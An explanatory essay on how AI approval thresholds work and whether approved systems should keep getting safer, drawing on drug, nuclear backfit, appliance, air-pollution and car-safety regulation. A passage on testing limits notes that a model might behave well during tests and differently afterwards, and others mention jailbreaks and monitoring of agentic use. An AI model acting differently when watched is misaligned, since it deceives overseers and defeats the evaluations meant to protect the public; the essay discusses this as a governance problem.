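# What keeps making AI systems safer after they have been approved

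## What an approval threshold decides and what it leaves open

An approval threshold is a standard that a developer must show its AI system meets before releasing it. Either the law or the developer sets the standard. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked this way for decades. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have written similar thresholds into their safety policies, mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

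Approval works in much the same way everywhere. Somebody gathers evidence about the system, compares it with the threshold, and allows or refuses release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller version built around a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. Everyone starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough. If the decision-maker refuses, the developer can usually add protections and try again.

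Approval settles whether a system may be released, but much less about the risk a year later, when many more people are using the system in ways its testers never tried. It also leaves open what, if anything, will keep lowering that risk, which depends partly on the kind of threshold the system passed.

### Three kinds of line

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, monitoring users, limiting access and protecting it from theft. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice from August 7, gives a recent example. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems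 and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Crossing a capability threshold therefore need not prevent a model's release, but it changes what the developer has to do first.

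A risk threshold is a limit on estimated harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as likelihood combined with severity and collects examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative threshold of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more, but no developer has adopted it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, quantifies severity (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident), but its criteria for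 accepting a risk include no figure for probability, so they lack the likelihood component of Koessler and colleagues' definition.

The remaining kind of threshold is about whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. That will probably require showing that the safeguards are hard to jailbreak, meaning that it is hard to word requests so that the model fails to refuse them. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Developers may disagree about what counts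 as a strong argument, since Anthropic concedes that they may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like.

In practice the thresholds work together. The capability test determines how demanding the safeguards have to be, and a risk estimate, where anyone has one, can explain why the other thresholds are set where they are. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They think risk thresholds are the most principled of the three because they refer to harm to society and can use the same units for a cyberattack and an epidemic. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide it is acceptable. And because a risk threshold leaves the choice of safeguards open, developers have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

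Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents, the worst events are rare, and researchers understand poorly why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information an estimate needs. A developer that must keep its estimated risk below a threshold also has a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions until the estimates improve.

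Some risk remains whichever threshold a developer uses. Anthropic describes this residual risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it approves a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Approving a model therefore means accepting some residual risk, which nobody can yet measure well.

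### Who does the approving

In late 2026, AI developers mostly approve their own systems. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

Governments play a smaller part. A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to some models for up to 30 days before release and explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Ten days later the administration made Anthropic pull its two most powerful models from the market, and by the end of the month the journalist Lee (2026) was calling the arrangement de facto licensing in *The US now has a de facto model licensing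 system*. The EU requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, mitigate risks and report, but does not require them to apply for a release permit.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, and finds that in all four a government agency defines the acceptable level of risk and the company has to prove that it meets it. US nuclear operators, for instance, must show that the risk of reactor core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. An AI developer, by contrast, usually sets the threshold itself, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

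### What the drug model would require

The usual proposal for changing this is an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Many rules have only one of these parts, since a government can demand tests without holding a veto, or restrict entry to a market without demanding tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power strengthens the other. The regulator can dictate how firms test because firms need the results to get approval, and firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard for launch is probably higher than their own.

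They also describe an incentive that lasts beyond approval. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for whatever it wants to sell next. This gives it a reason to behave well that has little to do with the drugs it already sells. AI developers also depend on a stream of new products, so one might expect the same effect. But the effect requires an outside approver, so it is missing when a company approves its own systems.

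Drug approval depends on conditions that are easy to forget because regulation has had a century to build them. Each drug is a well-defined molecule. The regulator knows which firms are developing drugs and can see that trials are taking place. Doctors know most of what can go wrong, and harms such as liver damage have established measurements. Trials are also large enough for ordinary statistics to apply.

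Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fits these conditions poorly in several ways. Companies that build on a model can fine-tune it, meaning train it on new data, or put it into software that gives it new abilities, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. Because of these changes, an incident with one modified model may reveal little about the next, whereas a thousand patients who take a drug all take the same one. The company that deploys a model may also not be its developer, and may have less expertise and less access to information about the model.

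Tests may not show whether a model meets an approval threshold. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is biased toward scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but AI developers have no comparable body of examiners. A regulator might see only some of the tests, or might never learn that a model exists, although very large training runs use so much computing power that they are hard to hide. Developers could also move to countries with lighter rules.

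Carpenter and Ezell count enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. US drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and the requirement for approval before sale came decades later, as the science of testing matured. They also acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a country can learn slowly from bad medicines, while the worst AI accidents might create conditions that are hard to escape.

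Even the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug, has had difficulty with oversight after approval. It can change a drug's label, withdraw the drug, or require the company to run further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Moore and Furberg of the studies that companies had committed to for new drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these 85 specific commitments to the agency, or 31%. The count is descriptive, covers only one year's drugs, and doesn't show whether the missing studies would have made anyone safer.

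### Why the risk moves when the model does not

The risk from a model can rise or fall after release even if its weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how it responds) have not changed since approval.

Wider use is the simplest cause. More users mean more chances for something to go wrong, and some new users will have worse intentions than the first ones. Koessler and colleagues list the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared, among the factors that determine risk. Testing the model will not measure these factors because they are not properties of the model.

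Developers and users can also make a model more capable without changing its weights by improving its scaffolding, the software that lets it search the web, run programs or work through a long task in steps. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world. Buhl and colleagues build a margin into their sample safety case. It allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus a limited amount of further training. Once the system has used up that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

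Attackers also improve, and a jailbreak nobody knew about during testing can be common knowledge a month later. Anthropic expects its safeguards against weapons misuse to keep meeting its own standard but doesn't guarantee it, because it faces "continually adaptive attackers".

Fixes made after approval can reduce the risk. A developer can add a better filter, watch accounts more closely or retrain the model to refuse a newly discovered kind of request, and outsiders can repair the software that the model might help somebody attack. The developer can also weaken a safeguard after approval, perhaps because customers complain about refusals, and this is called backsliding. The approval decision gives little indication of which of these changes will have the larger effect.

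Some thresholds can also shift over time. Where a danger existed before AI, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count marginal risk, the increase in risk that AI causes. That requires a baseline, and it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems that rivals already offer or will soon release. If it does, each developer can excuse a reckless release by saying it expects others to be reckless too. Some companies avoid this by using a fixed baseline, so that a rival's new release can't make a capability threshold easier to stay under. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

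### Three measures of improvement

Whether a released system has become safer depends on what one counts, and people who disagree about the answer are often counting different things.

Risk per use is the chance that a single use ends in harm. Total risk is the harm to expect from all uses together. If the failure rate is *r* and the number of uses is *N*, the expected number of failures is *r* × *N*. Here is an invented case in which a developer improves its safeguards after release while the product becomes more popular:

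| | Failure rate | Uses per year | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 100 |
| Later | 1 in 20 million | 3 billion | 150 |

The developer has halved the risk per use, but use has tripled, so the number of people who experience a failure each year has risen from 100 to 150. The developer could accurately report either change in a press release. To keep the total at 100, it would have had to cut the failure rate to a third of what it was, to one failure in 30 million uses.

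Risk relative to capability compares the residual risk with what the system is able to do. Suppose the developer replaces the model with a successor that scores twice as high on tests of dangerous ability and fails 1.5 times in 10 million uses instead of once. The failure rate divided by the score has fallen by a quarter, so in one sense the safeguards have improved, because they restrain a more dangerous model nearly as well as before. But risk per use has risen by half, and a billion uses now bring 150 failures instead of 100. The measure therefore helps in judging the quality of safeguards but is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. It is also rough, since a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

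Every numerical threshold involves a choice among these measures, usually through its units. Under a limit per flight-hour or per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents can still rise as people fly more or companies build more reactors. Koessler and colleagues use rocket launches to show how much a limit's scope matters. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. Scope also matters when AI models are approved one at a time. If ten models each passed by just meeting Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year, their combined risk would be about one in a million per year.

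Averages are also less suited to catastrophic risks than to common, limited harms such as bad medical advice, for which failures per use is a sensible measure. A handful of users may account for almost all the risk of a biological attack, and an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can use it repeatedly. A developer could therefore halve the average failure rate without reducing that risk.

The developer with 150 failures a year has broken no rule. Its system met the approval threshold at 100, and its failure rate has fallen since then. The developer probably knows more about the failures than anyone else, but it would have to pay for the next fix, and much of the benefit would go to others. People disagree about who has a reason to act once a system has been approved. Some think nothing more should be required of the developer, while some would rely on a regulator, a court, an insurer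 or the developer's own promises.

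## The case for leaving an approved system alone

If an approval threshold is set correctly, a system that passes it poses an acceptable risk, and the developer has done what society asked of it. On this view, the developer whose failures rose from 100 to 150 a year should have no further duty. Either 150 failures are still acceptable, or the threshold should have limited total failures.

An "acceptable" level of risk can mean the most that anyone should have to tolerate, or the level below which further reductions would cost more than they are worth. A developer that has met only the first standard may still have cheap improvements available, and it is hard to see why it should skip them. No such improvements remain once it meets the second. The case for leaving approved systems alone is therefore strongest when the approval threshold already accounts for the cost of further safety.

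### Better uses for the effort

An engineer who spends a month on an approved model can't spend that month on the next one, which will probably be more capable and which nobody has made safe yet. The first fixes to a system tend to bring the largest gains, so a month on the new model should usually prevent more harm. The developer can also change a new model before any customers depend on it.

The US nuclear industry makes a similar argument. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommends that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) simplify its hearings and carry out fewer inspections. The institute expects this to improve safety "by directing resources toward issues of risk significance". Its members would also save money, and the institute's claim alone is no evidence that they would spend the savings on safety.

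An AI developer that stops improving an approved model might move its safety staff to the next model, or it might spend the money on making the next model more capable. Opportunity cost justifies leaving the approved model alone only in the first case. Safety work on the two models also overlaps, since a better filter for the current model will often protect the next one.

Extra safeguards also burden users, because they use computing power and block legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a year, and 1,000 seriously harmful ones get past its safeguards. A new filter that catches half of those but wrongly refuses one in 10,000 legitimate requests would stop 500 harmful requests and refuse about 100,000 legitimate ones, or 200 for each harmful request stopped. That might be well worth it if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but not if they concern petty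 fraud. Some of the people refused might be doing protective work, such as looking for flaws in their own software.

### Room to plan

A reactor's owner spends billions of dollars before selling any electricity and can't move the plant afterwards. If the regulator can demand changes at any time, the owner has to plan for costs it can't estimate, and its lenders will charge for the uncertainty. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore wants strict criteria for changes the NRC imposes during construction. A May 2025 presidential order directed the NRC to tighten those criteria, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

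AI developers also pay to train a model before they earn anything from it. A customer that has tested its medical software with one version of a model may have to repeat the tests when the developer retrains the model or tightens a filter. Planning is even harder for the customer if the government may pull the model from the market, as the US administration did with Anthropic's two most powerful models in June 2026.

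But stability keeps bad decisions in place as well as good ones. Investors would presumably welcome a promise never to tighten any rule, so a regulator can't use their preference for stability to decide how much of it to provide.

### The US backfit rule

US nuclear law turns these arguments into a procedure. For a plant with an operating license, a backfit is a change to the plant, its procedures or its organization that results from a new NRC requirement, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, after the date of the license. Because the definition includes interpretations, the NRC can't avoid the backfit rule by reading an existing requirement more strictly instead of rewording it.

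The backfit rule is section 50.109 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. Its text, in eCFR's *Backfitting* as of July 2026, amounts to four questions:

1. Does the plant need the change in order to comply with its license, existing rules or its operator's written commitments? If so, the NRC can require it without a cost-benefit analysis.
2. Is the change necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety? If so, the NRC must require it, whatever it costs. The NRC can also redefine how much protection is adequate, again without applying the cost test.
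3. If neither applies, would the change bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection?
4. Would that increase justify the direct and indirect costs at that plant?

The NRC can impose a change of the last kind only if a documented analysis supports answering yes to both the third and fourth questions. NRC guidelines from 1990 call these changes "cost-justified substantial safety improvements". When an operator could achieve adequate protection in several ways, it can ordinarily choose among them and consider cost in doing so, but it must achieve adequate protection regardless of cost.

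The NRC's analysis of a proposed change includes opportunity cost. It considers the public's risk and workers' exposure, but also downtime, its own staff's time and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run. It must also consider how to schedule the change around other regulatory work at the plant.

Under the rule, operators of approved plants have no duty to look for improvements, but the NRC can still require one if it shows that the improvement is large enough and cheap enough. In later guidance, the NRC defends this process as a source of "discipline, predictability, and optimal use of NRC and licensee resources". The process may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists an update to how the NRC sets requirements for existing plants among the agency's September proposals.

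### Working through the cost test

To compare safety with cost, the NRC puts a dollar value on avoided radiation. It measures a population's total exposure in person-rem. One person-rem could be one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC calculates the dollar value of avoiding one person-rem by multiplying the health risk from that exposure by the value of a statistical life (the amount it counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death).

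In 1995 the NRC multiplied $3 million, its value for a life, by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000 to get $2,190, which it rounded to $2,000. In a 2015 draft, it raised the value of a life to $9 million and lowered the risk to 5.7 in 10,000, which gave a rounded result of $5,100. That figure shows how the test works but is not the current value, because the NRC (2022) later issued a final revision with a method for keeping the figure up to date.

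Take an invented upgrade that lowers the yearly chance of a severe accident by one in 100,000. The accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, and the plant will run for another 30 years. Ignoring the discount that analysts normally apply to future benefits, the upgrade is worth:

(1 / 100,000) × 2,000,000 × 30 = 600 person-rem avoided

600 × $5,100 = $3.06 million

At the draft's risk figure, 600 person-rem corresponds to about a third of one expected death. If only the avoided public dose counted, a $2 million upgrade would pass the cost test and a $10 million upgrade would fail. A real analysis could include other benefits, such as lower doses to workers. The cheaper upgrade would still have to qualify as a substantial increase in protection.

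At the 1995 value, the benefit would be only $1.2 million, so the $2 million upgrade would fail the cost test even though the plant is the same. The NRC took 27 years to issue the final revision of that value. A cost test can block a change to an approved system for good reasons, but it can also block one because a number used in the test is out of date.

### A requirement that the NRC dropped

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which several reactors at one site melted down, the NRC prepared a rule on accidents more severe than plants were designed for. The proposal included requirements for assessing doses from several sources of radiation at once. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes a public comment that agreed these requirements were backfits but argued that the NRC had not shown them to be necessary for adequate protection, and so had to justify them with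 a full backfit analysis. The NRC removed the requirements from the rule.

A defender of the backfit rule can say it worked as intended. A frightening accident creates pressure to require anything that sounds protective, and the rule made the NRC either justify its claim that a requirement was necessary or drop the claim. A critic can reply that Fukushima had just demonstrated the danger, and that the value of better information in a rare emergency is very hard to express in person-rem. Both points seem right. The episode doesn't show whether any plant became less safe, because operators could still prepare for such releases voluntarily.

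Judging changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Ten upgrades that each cut the remaining risk by 3% would together cut it by about 26%, yet the NRC might find none of them substantial by itself.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI

The case for leaving an approved system alone depends on the threshold being in the right place and the risk staying roughly where it was at approval. Neither condition currently holds for frontier AI, where residual risk is still too hard to measure for anyone to know that a threshold is in the right place. If the real risk is ten times the estimate, passing the threshold gives developers little reason to stop making the system safer.

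A good record after release may not reveal that a developer has underestimated the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer believes its model has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing one, but the true chance is one in 1,000. The model would still have about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. A developer can check its estimates of common harms, such as bad medical advice, against what happens after release, but it has to rely on tests, near misses and argument for the rare disasters that most frontier thresholds address.

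The risk also changes as attackers learn, use grows and better scaffolding makes the model more capable. A margin of safety would help. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements, which would let a developer leave a model alone while those assumptions hold, though this is more limited than permanent approval.

Another difference is that a reactor may run for decades after an upgrade, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within a year or two. If the reactor in the example had only one year left, the upgrade's benefit would fall from $3.06 million to $102,000. A short remaining life is a reason to work on the next model rather than upgrade the current one. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update every copy without rebuilding anything, so some improvements will be worth making even if the model will soon be replaced.

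### A better threshold or an endless duty

Today's frontier thresholds are rough and provisional, so it seems odd to treat passing one as final. Defenders of settled approvals can reply that the remedy is a better threshold. An open-ended duty to reduce risk would still face the measurement problem, because nobody can tell when a developer has reduced a risk enough without knowing how large it is. The developer might then work on whatever is easiest to measure.

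NRC officials are now making a similar argument about radiation. For decades US rules have required operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a requirement similar to the British ALARP duty. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA and rely on numerical limits and reporting thresholds. According to Power Magazine, the officials believe ALARA has produced excessive caution and "open-ended, subjective expectations at very low doses". They say the change would make the rules clearer without lowering safety.

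The dispute is partly about whether very low doses do any harm. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every additional dose, however small, adds proportionally to cancer risk. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* describes experts who want a scientifically justified level below which regulators need not be concerned, and others who warn against loosening protections based on the model. If doses below some level were harmless, operators would gain nothing by reducing them further. AI misuse has no obvious equivalent, since preventing one more successful attack is always worth something, so any stopping point for AI safeguards has to be based on their cost.

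In a September 18 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) singled out the ALARA proposal as a concern and questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms, which include 27 rulemakings. A July timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists December 31, 2026 as the date for the final radiation rule, so there is no record yet of how US plants would operate without ALARA.

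Regulators who adopt a better threshold must also decide whether it applies to systems that passed the old one. If it covers only new systems, those approved under the flawed threshold stay in use, which is the problem with grandfathering. If it covers every system, approvals are less settled than their defenders promised. The backfit rule was written to protect existing approvals, but where adequate protection is at stake, it lets the NRC redefine what is adequate and require existing plants to comply regardless of cost.

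### What evidence would favor this view

The case for leaving approved models alone would be much stronger if independent evaluators repeated the approval tests a year later, with the newest jailbreaks and scaffolding, and the models still passed. For common harms, developers could publish the failure rate they expected at approval alongside the rate they later observed. It would also help to know how much a month of safety work achieves on an approved model compared with its successor, and whether developers that stop work on the old model move its staff to the new one. Serious new failures in the repeated tests that developers could fix with little work would count against leaving the models alone, even if every model had passed an honestly run test before release.

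## The case for standards that rise over time

If evaluators repeat an approval test a year later and find failures that developers could fix cheaply, the approval threshold is below what developers can achieve. A rising standard is meant to close that gap by having the regulator tighten the requirement on a schedule, or whenever somebody shows that better performance is possible.

The argument for rising standards is mostly about cost and competition. Safety measures tend to get cheaper as engineers learn, so a level of safety that was too expensive to demand at approval may be affordable five years later. A company that pays for the improvement when its rivals don't may lose customers to them. If every company has to make the improvement by the same date, nobody can undercut the others by skipping it. The regulator also has to guess less about what is feasible, because it can point to a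 company that already performs at the new level.

Governments and consumer bodies have run programs with rising standards for decades, covering household appliances in Japan, toxic air pollution in the United States and car safety in Europe.

### Japan: the best product becomes the target

Japan has had energy efficiency standards since 1980, but the government seldom revised the early ones and set them mostly by negotiating with industry. They achieved little, according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (Arakawa and Akimoto, 2015). The Top Runner program, which began in 1999, bases its standards on measurements of products already on sale.

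Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy explains the procedure in its guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015). For each type of product, a government working group first decides how to measure efficiency. It then works with industry to measure every product on the market and takes the best result as its starting point. It adds the progress it expects engineers to make by a target year, three to ten years away. The group publishes a draft for comment, and a government committee approves the final version. The process usually takes about a year and a half.

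In the target year, the sales-weighted average of each manufacturer's products must meet the standard. A manufacturer can therefore keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. The government starts the next round as the target year approaches, or sooner if manufacturers reach the target early. The average time between setting a standard and its target year is 5.6 years (Siderius and Nakagami, 2012, *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*).

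A single unusual product could make the target unreasonable, so the working groups exclude custom-made goods, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and designs not yet shown to be safe and reliable. They also allow for size. The target for televisions, for example, is a formula that lets larger screens use more electricity.

Most products have improved more than expected. Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, reports that televisions improved by 60.6% between 2008 and 2012, when the government had expected 37%. Copying machines improved by 72.5% over nine years, against an expected 30.9%. Small wall-mounted air conditioners improved by only 16.3%, against an expected 22.4%. Siderius and Nakagami point out that if manufacturers meet targets easily, the targets may have been too weak. Kim's figures also include any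 progress that manufacturers would have made without a standard.

For air conditioners, Arakawa and Akimoto compared the rate of improvement before, during and after each standard:

| Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| 1988–1998, before the program | 0.9% |
| 1999–2004, under the 1999 standard | 3.4% |
| 2004–2005, between standards | 0.2% |
| 2006–2010, under the 2006 standard | 2.6% |
| 2010–2013, after the last target year | 0.1% |

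Steady technical progress would not produce this pattern, so the standards probably caused much of the improvement. But the evidence covers one product in one country, with no comparison group, and the 0.2% figure covers a single year.

The later improvement was also much more expensive. Arakawa and Akimoto found no statistically significant effect of the 1999 standard on prices, but estimated that the 2006 standard added 19%, or about 21,000 yen per unit in 2010. They estimate that the two standards together save 13,700 yen per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, because buyers spend less on electricity, but that the 2006 standard alone costs 26,800 yen per ton. Engineers had nearly exhausted the possible gains in compressors and fan motors by then. So a regulator can't assume that the next increase in a standard will be worth its cost just because earlier ones were.

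Inoue and Matsumoto (2019), in *An examination of losses in energy savings*, found that each air conditioner used less electricity after the program began, but households owned more of them and bought bigger refrigerators. These changes canceled out the savings. Similarly, growing use can raise an AI model's total risk even as the risk per use falls.

### The United States: a review every eight years

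Until 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to base its limits for toxic air pollutants on health risk, one pollutant at a time. In 20 years it finished standards for seven pollutants. Congress then told it to start from what the cleanest plants were already achieving. Under the resulting rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), existing plants in an industry with more than 30 plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, and new plants must match the best-controlled plant.

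At least every eight years, the EPA must check for "developments in practices, processes, or control technologies" and revise each standard if necessary. For the larger polluters, it must also assess the remaining risk once, within eight years of setting the standard. It must then eliminate cancer risks above 100 in a million, may leave those below one in a million alone, and can consider cost for risks in between. It does not have to reassess the risk in later reviews.

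A review can also correct omissions in the original standard. In *Louisiana Environmental Action v. EPA*, a 2020 case about pulp mills, a federal appeals court held that each review must cover every listed toxic pollutant the industry emits, including any the EPA failed to limit the first time.

*Clean Air Act NESHAP Assessment* (Shrager and Enoch, 2023) compared emissions of hazardous air pollutants from 14 industries in 1999 and 2020 and found drops of 41% to 98% by weight. Weighted by how strongly they cause cancer, emissions fell 35% to 99% in 13 of the industries but rose 18% among metal can makers. Those companies had cut the weight of their emissions by 89%, so a regulator that had tightened only the weight limit would have recorded a success despite the rise in cancer-weighted emissions.

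These figures don't separate the original standards from the later reviews, and they include any reduction that came from plants closing or producing less. Even the original standards had mixed effects. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, studied five of the most expensive, which the EPA issued between 1995 and 2000. Emissions fell substantially in printing and in pulp and paper while plants were preparing to comply. In oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture, the rules brought little or no additional reduction over that period.

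Oil refineries provide some evidence about the effects of tightening a standard later. In 2015 the EPA required them to monitor benzene, which causes cancer, around their boundaries. Average levels have dropped by half since monitoring began, according to *Benzene Pollution from Oil Refineries Decreased Nationally in Recent Years*, Environmental Defense Fund's summary of its study of 119 refineries. The study did not compare them with unmonitored refineries, so some of the drop may have other causes. Capital & Main, a nonprofit news outlet, reports that high readings often recurred at the same monitors, which suggests that operators had not fixed the underlying leaks. In a 2023 evaluation, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that 13 of 118 refineries had crossed the level that requires action and then exceeded it in at least 20 later weeks.

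The EPA has also struggled to carry out the reviews. In November 2021 it was late with reviews for 93 of 169 industry categories, and almost half of those were more than five years late, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). It had started only 28 of the 93, including 25 in response to court orders, legal settlements or the inspector general's recommendations. The eight-year deadline evidently has little effect unless somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

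The agency can also loosen a standard it has tightened. It set stricter limits for some coal-fired power plants in 2024 and repealed them in 2026. The Senate voted against taking up a resolution to block the repeal.

### Europe: five stars get harder to earn

Euro NCAP, a body backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests new cars and awards up to five stars. A carmaker can legally sell a car with no stars, so the pressure to score well comes from buyers and publicity. Every few years Euro NCAP uses crash research to make the tests harder, and it announces the changes in advance so carmakers can design for them.

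Auto Express, a British car magazine, describes some of the additions. In 2020, Euro NCAP introduced a moving barrier that shows how dangerous a large car would be to people in a smaller one. Since 2023, a car has needed further features to earn full marks, such as the ability to detect motorcyclists and a child left inside.

Euro NCAP's ratings predict what happens in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied collisions between cars and found that those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, counting severe and fatal injuries, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. This supports the ratings as a measure of safety, but it doesn't show that harder tests made cars safer, and the study came out long before the recent changes. The European Commission says that Euro NCAP has significantly influenced car design "together with key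 legislative provisions", which seems a fair division of credit. Carmakers can also design for the particular crashes in the tests.

Euro NCAP can change its tests without waiting for a legislature, which makes it easier to keep up with technology. But five-star cars from 2015 and 2025 passed different tests, so buyers need to know the year as well as the number of stars.

### When doing well raises the target

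If a company knows its best result will become next year's requirement, it has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Soviet factories, for example, a manager who beat the plan could expect a tougher one the following year.

Martin Weitzman worked out the incentive in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a company earns a reward *b* for each unit by which it beats its target, and the next target rises by a fraction *λ* of any excess. The interest rate is *r* per period. One extra unit of performance brings in *b* today but raises the next target by *λ*, which costs the company *bλ* next period and a diminishing amount in each period after that. Discounted to the present, those future losses add up to *bλ* / (*r* + *λ*). What remains of the reward is:

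*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

If the interest rate is 10% a year and the target rises each year by half of any excess, the company keeps 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, of the reward. If the regulator resets the target every eight years instead, the interest rate over each period is about 114%, and the company keeps about 70%. Infrequent reviews preserve more of the incentive to do well, but they leave the standard out of date for longer. In Weitzman's model, the target can ease when performance falls back. A standard that never eases would punish a one-time success more heavily.

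In the formula, a company's own performance determines its target. Under Top Runner, the best product on the market sets the target, so an average manufacturer can improve without raising it. The leading manufacturer still faces the ratchet effect, but it may gain overall, since its rivals have to spend money catching up with something it already makes. The American approach spreads the effect further. In an industry of 100 plants, the top 12% is 12 plants, and each accounts for a twelfth of the average.

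This protection would be weaker for AI, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. One developer's result could move the standard for everybody, and the leaders could fairly easily hold back together, even without an explicit agreement.

A regulator can reduce the problem by fixing several years of increases in advance, so that nothing a company does today changes them. But the schedule then won't reflect what companies learn in the meantime. Independent testing makes it harder to hide good performance, though it can't reveal an improvement that a company decided not to build. Governments can also reward companies for meeting future standards early. Siderius and Nakagami describe tax reductions for efficient cars in Japan, and a public purchasing law that led manufacturers to adopt better technology before the target year.

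Japanese manufacturers' air conditioners barely improved after each target year. The companies may have been saving improvements for the next round of targets, or they may have run out of affordable ones.

### Old products under a new rule

A stricter standard for new products can keep old ones in use. Howard Gruenspecht described how this happens with car emissions standards in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). Cleaner cars cost more, so some owners keep their old ones longer. Those older cars are the dirtiest on the road, and grandfathering exempts them from the new rule.

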